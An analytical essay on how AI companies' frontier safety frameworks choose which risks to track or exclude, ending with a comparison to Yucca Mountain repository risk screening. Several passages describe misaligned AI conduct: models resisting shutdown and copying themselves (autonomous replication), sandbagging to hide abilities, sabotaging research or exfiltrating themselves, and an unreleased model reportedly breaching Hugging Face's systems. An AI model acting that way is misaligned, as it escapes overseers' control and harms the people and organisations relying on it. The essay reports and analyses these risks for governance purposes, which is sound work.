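For risks in the second tier, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries of its findings where feasible. These risks have no High or Critical thresholds, but they can still affect what the company does. For instance, because of long-range autonomy, a model that reaches High in any Tracked Category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment. Outsiders can also use the second tier to see which risks narrowly missed the main list. Persuasion is not in either tier.

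OpenAI may soon change the tests. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, and that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. The April 2025 version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra*, which links to that version and names Astra as the first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

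### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The Frontier Model Forum's "heightened marginal risk" and OpenAI's "net new" both compare a model with what people could do without it. The result depends on which tools count as already available, and companies differ on this. OpenAI compares a model with a world that has no frontier AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The Forum reports that Microsoft compares its models with tools available now, including models that anyone can download. Meta counts other companies' frontier models among the existing tools.

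Suppose a company finishes a model that could guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon, a month after a rival released one with the same ability. Compared with the tools of 2021, the new model makes a new outcome possible, but it adds almost nothing to what is already on the market. Because the rival's release raised the baseline, the company could conclude that the outcome is no longer net new, even though the danger has not fallen. The Forum calls the cumulative effect "risk creep". If each of ten releases raises the chance of an attack by 5% over the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they raise it by 63%.

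Fixed baselines also have drawbacks. The Forum argues that they could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that they don't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI. These arguments are reasonable when a company is deciding how strict its safeguards should be, but weaker when it is deciding whether to take a danger off the list, because it can examine a danger and still conclude that its own model adds little to it.

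OpenAI makes these two decisions separately. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. The category stays on the list, and OpenAI continues to test for it.

### An illustration with five risks

As an illustration, the table applies the published criteria to five risks. The verdicts are not the companies' own. Each of the first four rows combines one of the Forum's features with the closest OpenAI test. The last row is an OpenAI test with no Forum equivalent.

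| Criterion | Biological weapons | Harmful manipulation | Nuclear weapons | Discrimination | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable path to severe harm | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Severe enough | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Not on OpenAI's definition | Yes, by definition |
| Adds to what was possible | Yes | Yes, in scale and cost | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
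| Immediate or irreversible | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Probably |
| Measurable (OpenAI only) | Yes, indirectly | Partly | Not outside classified work | Yes | Not yet |

Biological weapons meet both sets of criteria. An epidemic could kill thousands, and nobody could undo it. OpenAI tests whether models can supply sensitive information at five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Even for this risk, staff have to judge how well a model's test performance reflects the help it would give in a real laboratory.

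Developers disagree about whether harmful manipulation is severe enough to include. OpenAI removed persuasion because it judged that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The "net new" test would probably not have excluded it, since a campaign that cheaply tailors its message to each of ten million voters is new even though propaganda is old. Whether the harm is severe depends on how long a chain of causes one accepts. A stolen election kills nobody directly, but a campaign that incited mass violence might kill thousands, and OpenAI's test requires only one plausible threat model of that kind. Five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework and tied the new threshold to expected harm "at severe scale".

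Nuclear weapons easily meet the severity criterion. OpenAI made them a Research Category mainly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting, which suggests that they failed on measurability. The Forum's four features do not include measurability, so the argument there would be about how much a model helps a bomb-maker who still needs fissile material.

Whether nuclear weapons make the short list also depends on how a company groups risks into domains. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon each have a single CBRN domain, so a strong case for including biological weapons also includes nuclear weapons. OpenAI judged the parts of CBRN separately. It also split its old model autonomy category into three, then tracked self-improvement and moved the other two parts to the research tier.

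Discrimination is probably the easiest of the five to measure, since testers can give a model pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. But it fails OpenAI's severity test because lost jobs and refused loans are not deaths or grave injuries, and economic damage counts only if it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if an employer reverses a decision, the applicant cannot recover the years spent out of work. The Forum's phrase "severe harm to many people" leaves more room for such losses. According to METR, NVIDIA's framework does not focus solely on catastrophic risk and includes unlawful discrimination at scale alongside CBRN and cyberattack.

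Whether autonomous replication makes the short list depends heavily on how it is defined. OpenAI defines it as a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, all without using capabilities from a Tracked Category. The last condition makes a plausible path to severe harm harder to find, because a runaway model might well do its damage by hacking, which OpenAI counts under cybersecurity. OpenAI judged the threat models too immature to justify tracking the capability. METR reports that Magic, which develops coding models, includes the same capability among its four main threat models.

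Reasonable people could fill in several cells of the table differently. Even without new facts about what a model can do, manipulation would pass the severity test if a developer counted indirect deaths, and the risk from nuclear weapons might become measurable if the developer gained access to classified testing.

### The effect of requiring a measurement

Requiring that a risk be measurable is practical because, without a test, nobody can tell when a model has reached a threshold that calls for more safeguards. But whether a good test exists depends on how long researchers have worked on the problem, how much money they have had and what information they are allowed to see. The existence of a test gives no evidence about how likely or serious the harm is. A developer can therefore leave out a grave danger because researchers have not yet learned to measure it well.

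Doubt about a measurement can keep a risk that is still being considered off OpenAI's list, but once a risk is listed, the same doubt leads to more caution. OpenAI explains in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold simply because it could not rule this out.

The requirement also gives a developer little reason to fund better tests, since a good test could require it to track another risk. OpenAI's promise to invest in its Research Categories partly addresses this concern, although it has set no deadline for making any of them Tracked Categories. Research on sandbagging matters because a model that can hide its abilities makes the results for every Tracked Category less reliable. Until it has a better solution, OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome the problem, or to assume a cautious upper limit for what the model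 can do.

A company can list a domain without having a settled test for it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers use whatever evidence is available to make a strong argument that the risk is low. Ease of measurement still affects what the company evaluates. Its threshold for automated research applies to fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but its evaluations concentrate on AI for now. Anthropic chose this focus because progress in AI is easier to assess and because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner.

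A company may list a risk that it cannot yet measure, as OpenAI does with harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattack but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand. Listing the risk has not produced a threshold, but readers can at least see that the company recognises the danger and has not worked out how to assess it.

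### What the frameworks cover

Chemical and biological weapons are the only danger that all eight frameworks in the table cover. All but Anthropic's include cyberattack, and all but Meta's include some form of autonomy, automated research or loss of control. None has a separate domain for discrimination, privacy or misinformation.

Similar labels can hide differences in coverage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists all of CBRN, for example, but the thresholds in its upper two tiers refer only to chemical and biological threats.

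The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon are based on METR's December 2025 survey, and these companies may have revised their frameworks since. The survey gives no version numbers for the last four companies.

| Company and framework | Version and date | Domains covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
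| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025; still in use on 1 September 2026, with a rewrite under way | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.0, 22 September 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
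| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | As surveyed in December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | As surveyed in December 2025 | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | As surveyed in December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research and development |
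| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | As surveyed in December 2025 | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research and development |

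## Which reasons for leaving a risk out hold up?

Developers have explained only some of the gaps in their frameworks. Their published reasons fall into four types: the science is immature, another team handles the risk, the risk does not fit the company's models or customers, or the model adds little danger overall. Campos and colleagues propose that a reason for leaving out a risk must show that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply. Some of the published reasons would show neither, even if true. They may still support a smaller decision, such as postponing a threshold while research continues.

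### The science is immature

Cohere set aside catastrophic risks in its safety framework because it judged that studies of them lacked mature methods. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving out one risk, persuasion. In a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive models and said it was consulting experts, but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments".

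There is a good argument for waiting to make a full commitment, which under Anthropic's earlier policy meant naming a capability level and the safeguards it would require. If researchers cannot say how persuasive a model must be before it endangers an election, any threshold is a guess. A threshold set too low restricts useful products needlessly, and one set too high gives false reassurance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic itself called the lists of required controls in its older policies overly rigid.

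In their Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer object to the footnote. They credit Anthropic with admitting the gap, but argue that a lack of understanding does not justify leaving persuasion out, though a well-supported upper bound on the risk of catastrophe from it would. They also point to Anthropic's promise, elsewhere in the policy, to make a compelling case that no threat model it had left unevaluated posed a substantial risk, which it could hardly do for a capability it did not understand.

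Not understanding a risk does not make its expected size small, either. Suppose a developer's staff think there is a 90% chance that a risk has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a 10% chance that they have misunderstood it and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in 1,000 per year, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they are wrong. Research would be especially valuable in such a case.

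Collman and his co-authors go further and want developers to publish numerical estimates for every source of risk, including those nobody has thought of. They accept that such numbers would be little more than guesses, but reply that a published guess can be criticized and corrected. They also believe that building superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their narrower argument about persuasion does not depend on that belief.

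Anthropic could have treated persuasion the way it treated cyber operations in the same policy. It did not know where to set a threshold for cyber operations either, so it placed them under "ongoing assessment". It committed to consulting experts, running specialised tests before or after a model's release, and documenting any important results, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months. For persuasion it mentioned only the consultation, although the footnote links to its own research on measuring how persuasive its models are.

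Immaturity is therefore a good reason to delay setting a threshold, but not to delay studying the risk. Cohere's argument is weaker than Anthropic's because Cohere applies it to a whole class of risks, and other companies were already testing for some of them with the same imperfect methods. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, its rivals find it harder to call the measure impractical or premature.

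### Another team handles it

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It said that the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and that it would instead handle the risk through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

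Only the first reason concerns the size of the danger, but the second rests on a sound idea. Tests of a model in isolation reveal little about an influence campaign, because the harm depends on how many accounts the operator controls, who reads the messages and whether they believe them. Investigators who can watch accounts for weeks are better able to notice a campaign than testers who question a model before its release.

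Anthropic makes a more specific version of this argument in its February 2026 risk report, which lists the company's research programmes on risks outside its main threat models. Its Safeguards research covers child safety, political bias, self-harm and the encouragement of users' delusions; its Economic Index tracks effects on jobs; and its Threat Intelligence team monitors the use of its models in cyberattacks. Readers can look up what each programme has published, which they can't do when a company says only that it takes other risks seriously.

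However, the other team may do a different job. Misuse investigators act after release and do not measure how persuasive a new model is. Their findings do not automatically oblige the company to strengthen its safeguards before the next release.

Thirteen months after removing manipulation from its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI listed it as a risk category again in another published document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements. OpenAI had not changed its method much. The new requirements seem a likelier reason for restoring the category than new evidence about persuasion. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not restored it to the *Preparedness Framework*.

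A company can reasonably move a risk out of a framework and assign it to another team if it names the team and the team does the work the framework would have required. But the transfer is not evidence that the risk is negligible, so OpenAI's case for exclusion depends on its first reason, which relies on the company's own definition of severe harm.

### The risk does not fit the company's models or customers

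Cohere also cites its business setting, and its framework concentrates on the harms that can arise when companies use its models. Of all the reasons, this one comes closest to the rule's second ground, that a risk is unlikely to apply.

The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a supplier usually knows who its business customers are, has contracts with them and can cut off their access. Thinking about customers also led Cohere to include risks that most frameworks omit, such as illegal discrimination, which an employer could easily commit by using a model to screen job applicants.

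What a model can do does not depend on which customers the company expects. A customer's employee may misuse the model, a thief may copy it, or a customer may build a public chatbot with it. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), people can run the model without being customers.

Business use makes some catastrophic risks more likely. Among other dangers, Anthropic's February report examines whether a misaligned model could sabotage research inside other AI companies or distort decisions inside major governments. Both dangers depend on powerful organisations relying heavily on the model. A developer that sells only to large organisations would therefore have more reason to study them than one that sells only to hobbyists.

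Claims about the model itself are easier to check. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would treat a model as below both of its thresholds for automated AI research if the model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Outsiders can give the model comparable tasks and see whether they get the same result.

Such claims become outdated as models improve. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased system called Model 2, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in capability. A developer in that position can no longer use those tests to show that a risk does not apply.

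A fact about a model or its customers can justify leaving out a particular harm for a particular model. For example, a text-only model cannot forge a video. But the fact that a developer sells to businesses is too broad to justify leaving out all catastrophic risks at once.

### The model adds little, or defenders gain as much

In 2025, Anthropic did not fully exclude cyber operations, but it set no threshold for them. It was concerned about models that could significantly enhance or automate destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of previously unknown software flaws. It set no threshold because, by the time models could do this, the evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example because of the defensive use of similar capabilities. For CBRN weapons, by contrast, it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

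The distinction is sensible because a model that finds a flaw in a browser can help the browser's maker repair it, whereas instructions for making a nerve agent do little to help its victims. A developer that restricts its model's hacking skills too tightly might keep them from defenders while attackers use another company's model.

Evidence from the following year is less reassuring. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The company cited this as evidence that catastrophic risks from AI are not hypothetical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In its September 2026 threat report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI lets attackers work faster, attack more of a target's systems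 and use fewer resources.

These findings do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because defenders can repair the flaws that Mythos Preview found, and a study of attackers who misused Anthropic's models cannot measure what defenders gained. But a developer should consider what attackers gain, as well as the balance between the two. If a model reveals 1,000 flaws and defenders repair 900 before anyone exploits them, defenders have done far better than attackers, but attackers can still exploit the other 100.

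A related argument is that a model adds nothing to what rival models already make possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) puts conditions on this argument. They apply if the company finds that models like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with others. Its risk report must then:

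- compare its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors
- explain how the comparison affected the decision
- describe any benefits of continuing
- describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small.

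These conditions are demanding, but they apply only to risks that Anthropic has assessed. When it leaves a risk out, it only has to publish its general criteria for choosing risks. The policy therefore requires more explanation when Anthropic accepts a risk on its list than when it leaves a risk off.

A developer cannot know that its model adds little to a risk, or that defenders gain as much from the model as attackers do, until it has examined the risk. Either finding may justify lighter safeguards, but not skipping the examination.

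### No reason at all

Amazon and xAI did not list manipulation among their risk domains when METR surveyed the frameworks in December 2025, and neither company explained why. A practical defence of giving no reason is that a framework is a set of commitments, and few people would read one that explained every AI Risk Repository entry it left out.

That defence works for obscure entries but not for manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023, Google DeepMind added manipulation in 2025, and all six taxonomies compared earlier include influence at scale. Readers cannot tell whether Amazon and xAI studied the risk and judged it minor, assigned it to another team or never discussed it. Anthropic's footnote on persuasion was only two sentences long, but it gave critics a stated reason they could dispute.

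### How exclusions have aged

Google DeepMind added its first threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, describes the threshold as exploratory. Google DeepMind had much the same immature research to draw on as Anthropic had four months earlier, and it chose to list the risk with a provisional threshold. Its decision shows that a company can list a risk before the science is mature. It does not prove that manipulation can be catastrophic, because a company can also be wrong to add a risk.

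By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect in February, has no thresholds for radiological or nuclear weapons and no longer places cyber operations under ongoing assessment. The table compares the two policies with a separate framework that the company published between them to comply with the law.

| Risk | Policy version 2.2, May 2025 | Compliance framework, as announced in December 2025 | Policy versions 3.0 and 3.4, February and July 2026 |
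|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Covered | Threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Threshold | Covered | No threshold |
| Cyber operations | Ongoing assessment, no threshold | Covered | No threshold |
| Manipulation | Left out, with a reason | Not mentioned | No threshold |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | Covered | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Not mentioned | Threshold |

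GovAI found no explanation for these removals in version 3.0. It suggests that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but this is a guess. It also notes that cyber operations had never been a formal category, so that change is smaller than it looks.

The public change log does not explain why Anthropic removed nuclear weapons from the list but kept chemical weapons. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and directs readers to a separate account of its reasoning. The main argument for the rewrite, as GovAI summarises it, is that a single company cannot keep the risk from the whole industry low and would fall behind if it slowed down alone. This argument concerns how much Anthropic should promise to do about a risk, so it does not explain why the two kinds of weapon were treated differently.

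In the log's entries for the next three versions, 3.1 to 3.3, the company recorded a clearer definition of the threshold for automated research, new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It did not mention the missing domains in any of them. Yet in May 2025 it had logged a much smaller exclusion, when it amended a footnote to exclude more kinds of malicious insider from the scope of one of its security standards.

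The compliance framework covers the risks missing from the voluntary policy, but Anthropic doesn't explain there why it removed them from that policy. Anthropic published the framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), shortly before a Californian law took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the framework would meet its legal obligations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would reflect what the company believes best practice should be. If so, the 2026 policy implies that best practice does not require a threshold for cyberattack, and Anthropic does not argue for this in either document.

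The announcement also praised the law for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. About two months later, Anthropic dropped three risks from its voluntary policy without explanation. The compliance framework already covered all three.

The best clue to Anthropic's reasoning is an appendix to its February risk report, which lists the company's criteria for choosing threat models. Anthropic looks for threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and where AI clearly adds risk beyond that from other technologies and background conditions. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning would be hard to get.

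Readers can guess why some risks failed these criteria. AI may have no clear role in nuclear weapons if the main obstacle is getting fissile material, and cyberattacks have historically killed few people. But Anthropic explains how it applied the criteria only for the threats it kept. For sabotage, it gives a rough calculation that if AI models made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half that of the catastrophe. It gives no similar calculation for cyberattacks. The criterion about history also has an exception for cases where AI changes the pattern, and Mythos Preview's discoveries look like such a case.

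Anthropic's advice to governments makes the omission harder to understand. In June 2026, the company proposed obligations for frontier developers in a document it describes as addressing the most serious risks from frontier AI (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web reports that the document names four categories of catastrophic risk, including the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities. Version 3.4 of the company's voluntary policy, published the following month, still had no cyber threshold. The two positions can be reconciled, since a company might want the law to cover cyberattack while reserving its voluntary policy for something else.

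The argument that cyber risk is not catastrophic enough on its own, which Mowshowitz said he understood, also has a weakness, because a capability can fail the severity test by itself and still be a necessary step towards a harm that passes. Anthropic's account of sabotage, a risk it kept, includes models inserting and exploiting security vulnerabilities, and one of its pathways is a model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic can study these uses of cyber skills under sabotage, but this would not cover a criminal group that uses the model to attack a hospital network.

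Companies therefore both add and remove exclusions, often within months, and outsiders rarely learn why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that without change logs that give reasons, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a legitimate adaptation from a weaker standard. Anthropic's log lists changes for these domains but gives no reasons, so outsiders can see what changed but still cannot easily make that distinction.

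### Is scientific agreement too much to ask?

None of the company exclusions described above clearly satisfies the rule of Campos and colleagues, because no company has shown scientific agreement that the risk it left out is negligible or does not apply. This is partly because the companies have argued badly and partly because the standard is too high.

Experts can easily agree on simple facts about a model, such as whether it can produce video, but they have much more difficulty agreeing on persuasion or loss of control, where researchers dispute basic mechanisms. In a disputed field, the rule would prevent almost any exclusion. Defenders of the rule can reply that this is intended, since experts who disagree about whether something is dangerous have not shown that it is safe.

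A Delphi survey could help a developer measure how far experts agree that a risk is negligible. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. Campos and colleagues suggest this method for a related purpose. In their example, experts name the hacking task a model would have to master to raise by 10 percentage points the odds that a criminal group deploys malware in a large American company.

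A survey would still require judgement. Suppose 17 of 20 experts consider a risk negligible and three do not. If those three are the only ones who have studied the latest models, their dissent should count for more than three votes out of 20. Someone also has to choose the panel and decide how small a risk must be to count as negligible. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should, in principle, use democratic processes to set the level of risk that society accepts. If the company both chooses the experts and defines "negligible", it could get agreement for almost any exclusion.

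Agreement can also become outdated. Panels that met in early 2025 could not have known what Mythos Preview would find. The rule calls for documentation but sets no limit on how long a finding remains valid, so a company could keep citing a consensus that the panel's members had abandoned.

### Who has to prove what

Demanding agreement is partly a decision about who bears the burden of proof. Campos and colleagues place it on the developer, as do Collman and colleagues, who want companies to show that the threats they have not evaluated together pose little risk. The developer is the natural party to bear it because it has the model, the test results and the data on how people use the product, and it profits from the release.

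A developer also has an incentive to overlook risks. GovAI reports that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly on the grounds that the old version created perverse incentives. Crossing a threshold could require very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. A company has the same incentive earlier, when it decides whether to have a threshold at all.

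Developers can fairly object that the work of justifying exclusions could become endless. Anyone can easily publish a new risk, but showing that it is negligible may take months of expert work. Some entries in the taxonomies are vague, others duplicate each other, and a few are hard to accept as harms. If developers had to show that every entry is negligible, critics could use up the time of a company's safety staff without making anyone safer.

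METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on European rules, requires the developer to always assess four risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer cannot exclude any of these for any reason. It also considers other risks and selects those that arise from its models' advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact at scale. An earlier draft, from August 2025, also had the developer state in its model cards which risks it had considered and why it included or excluded each one.

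METR does not present the example as its own view of an ideal framework. A clear advantage of the approach is that nobody has to argue about whether scientists agree on the four named risks, and neither Anthropic's footnote nor OpenAI's transfer of persuasion would be enough to remove manipulation. The drawback is that a risk overlooked when the list was written would get weaker protection, and any fixed list will become outdated.

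### Would a weaker standard let too much through?

The simplest alternative to requiring scientific agreement is to accept any reason that a company states openly. This standard would be better than silence, and Amazon and xAI would fail it on manipulation. But a company could meet it by writing one weak sentence, and almost every other exclusion described here would pass, including Cohere's decision to set aside catastrophic risks as a class.

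A middle standard would accept an exclusion if the developer gives evidence that the risk is low, outsiders can check that evidence, and experts the company did not choose have found no serious flaw in it. It would not require every expert to agree. Anthropic's use of software tasks to rule out automated research could meet this standard for a weak model, as long as the tests still worked. To support its judgement about the severity of persuasion, OpenAI would need to analyse how influence campaigns could lead to mass deaths and explain why its models would not make this much more likely. The immaturity argument would fail because it offers no evidence that the risk is low.

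Under the middle standard, reviewers may still miss a flaw in a field with little research. The right level of proof probably depends on what the company proposes to do. If it wants to stop examining a severe risk, it is reasonable to demand something close to scientific agreement, since the company may never look at that risk again. If it will keep testing and only wants to postpone setting a threshold, a reasoned judgement that outsiders can inspect should be enough.

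Developers have a plausible case for giving a few risks extra attention. Anthropic argues that this is a more promising way to develop robust safeguards than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, partly because the resulting safeguards and analyses often apply to other risks too. Building a classifier (a program that screens a model's inputs and outputs) to block requests about biological weapons may help engineers build one for cyberattacks, and monitoring for sabotage may catch other misbehaviour. Anthropic also chose sabotage partly because early work on it would prepare the company for other priority threats. With limited staff, three thorough assessments could well protect people better than ten shallow ones.

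But the argument supports giving some risks less attention, not leaving them out. A company can concentrate its most intensive work on three domains and still run basic tests on ten others. The claim that safeguards generalise also needs evidence. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic can rule out misalignment risk in general by ruling out eight listed pathways. He compares this to testing a model on examples it has already seen. If staff designed their defences with those eight pathways in mind, success against them is weak evidence about a ninth. The same doubt applies to whole risk domains. A developer that relies on generalisation could test it by choosing a risk it has left out, such as large-scale manipulation, and checking whether safeguards built for other purposes would detect or stop it.

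## How do older safety fields record what they leave out?

Nuclear engineers and information security auditors have long had to justify in writing what they leave out. The most detailed public example comes from nuclear waste disposal, where analysts must consider what could happen to a buried store over many thousands of years but cannot model all of it.

### The list for Yucca Mountain

In June 2008, the US Department of Energy (DOE) applied for a licence to build a repository for spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste under Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal regulator, reviewed the application under its rules for the site, 10 CFR Part 63. The rules limit the radiation dose that a person living nearby may receive, so DOE had to predict that dose. It first had to decide which phenomena to include in the calculation.

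Analysts call these phenomena features, events and processes. A feature is a part or condition of the site, such as the metal package that holds the waste. An event, such as magma breaking into the tunnels, is brief compared with the period under study. A process, such as corrosion of the package, continues for much or all of that period. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository SAR*, the safety analysis report in the application, lists 374 features, events and processes and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. According to a 2010 draft of the regulator's review, NRC staff examined DOE's arguments for excluding 222 of them, which leaves 152 in the calculation.

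DOE started from an international database and had listed 328 items by the time it recommended the site. Its specialists then expanded and reorganised the list and compared it with lists from other countries. DOE also had a second list drawn up independently, by dividing what the repository has to do into smaller and smaller functions, and checked the main list against it. An independent list can reveal omissions that a team is unlikely to notice by rereading its own.

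FindLaw's copy of section 63.114 requires a technical basis "for either inclusion or exclusion" of specific features, events and processes. Under the rule that Campos and colleagues propose for AI, developers would justify only what they leave out.

### Three permitted grounds

The NRC's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan*, the guidance for staff who assessed the application, accepts three grounds for exclusion: low probability, low consequence and regulation.

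Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limits on performance assessments* (2010), DOE's assessments "shall not include consideration of" very unlikely items, meaning those with less than one chance in 100 million per year. If estimates of a probability vary, the mean is compared with this cut-off, so a few high estimates can keep an item in. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of an event at one in a billion and a tenth expert puts it at one in 5 million. The mean is about one in 48 million, so the event stays in, although nine of the ten would have excluded it.

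DOE could exclude a more likely item for low consequence if leaving it out would not significantly change the predicted doses or releases of radioactive material. It excluded erosion on this basis. NRC staff record DOE's estimate that at most 6 centimetres of ground would wear away in 10,000 years, while the waste would lie at least 200 metres down. Even a hundred times that much erosion would not expose the waste. DOE also excluded the effect of holes drilled for rock bolts, after simulations showed that the holes would increase seepage into the tunnels by less than 2%.

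The third ground, regulation, applies where the rules put a subject out of scope. DOE included past and present increases in greenhouse gases under climate change, but excluded the effects of future changes in human activity because the rules bar speculation about how human behaviour will change. Excluding an effect on this ground does not show that it is small, since future emissions could alter rainfall at the site. Such an exclusion would fail the rule of Campos and colleagues. It still has an advantage over one based on a company's own definition of severe harm, because a public authority set the limit before the applicant relied on it.

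Some exclusions did not fit these grounds neatly and depended on judgement, even though the field has numerical limits. For several very unlikely phenomena, DOE could not calculate a probability well enough to use the cut-off. It argued instead, without precise figures, that they would barely change the predicted dose because they were both unlikely and limited in effect, and it recorded them under low consequence.

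DOE also excluded "inadequate quality control and deviations from design", relying on the management controls it planned for the repository. This is one of the weaker exclusions, because it assumes that DOE will apply those controls as promised. DOE partly compensated by including early failures of waste packages caused by defects in manufacturing or handling.

An exclusion could apply to one assessment and not another. DOE included volcanic activity when it calculated the dose to a nearby resident, but left it out when it assessed compliance with the separate groundwater standard, whose rules also exclude events with a yearly chance between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million. A reader who saw only the groundwater assessment might conclude that DOE had ignored volcanoes.

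### How small exclusions add up

An earlier version of *Limits on performance assessments* expressed the probability cut-off as one chance in 10,000 within 10,000 years. This is almost the same as the yearly figure. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, and each year is independent of the others, its chance of happening at least once in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in 100 million and n is 10,000, the answer is one in 10,000. For probabilities this small, multiplying p by n gives nearly the same result.

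The period matters as much as the yearly probability. DOE also had to estimate doses for up to a million years, and it left out of that assessment whatever it had excluded for the first 10,000 years. An event exactly at the cut-off has about a 1% chance of happening over a million years.

The cut-off applies to each item, and section 63.342 sets no limit on the total probability of everything an analyst excludes, so risks that are negligible individually can add up to one that is not. If all 222 excluded items were independent events exactly at the cut-off, the chance of at least one happening would be about 2.2% within 10,000 years and about 89% within a million years. The true figures would be far lower, because DOE excluded many of the items on other grounds and an item's probability can be well below the cut-off.

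Low consequences can also accumulate. If 20 effects each increased seepage by 2% and the increases compounded, seepage would rise by about 49%, but an analyst who tested the effects one at a time would find none worth including.

### Why an analyst cannot discard a hazard in pieces

Analysts can get around a probability cut-off, perhaps without meaning to, by dividing a hazard into smaller categories. Suppose the cut-off is one in 100 million per year, and damaging earthquakes at a site have a combined chance of one in 10 million per year. An analyst could divide them by fault and magnitude into 20 kinds, each with a chance of one in 200 million per year, and discard every one.

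The Yucca Mountain rules prevent this by grouping events before the final decision. As DOE quotes them, the rules put every initiating event that could arise from "a common natural process" into one event class, so all credible earthquakes at the site belong to the same class. DOE first screened individual items, then formed classes from the events that remained and screened those classes.

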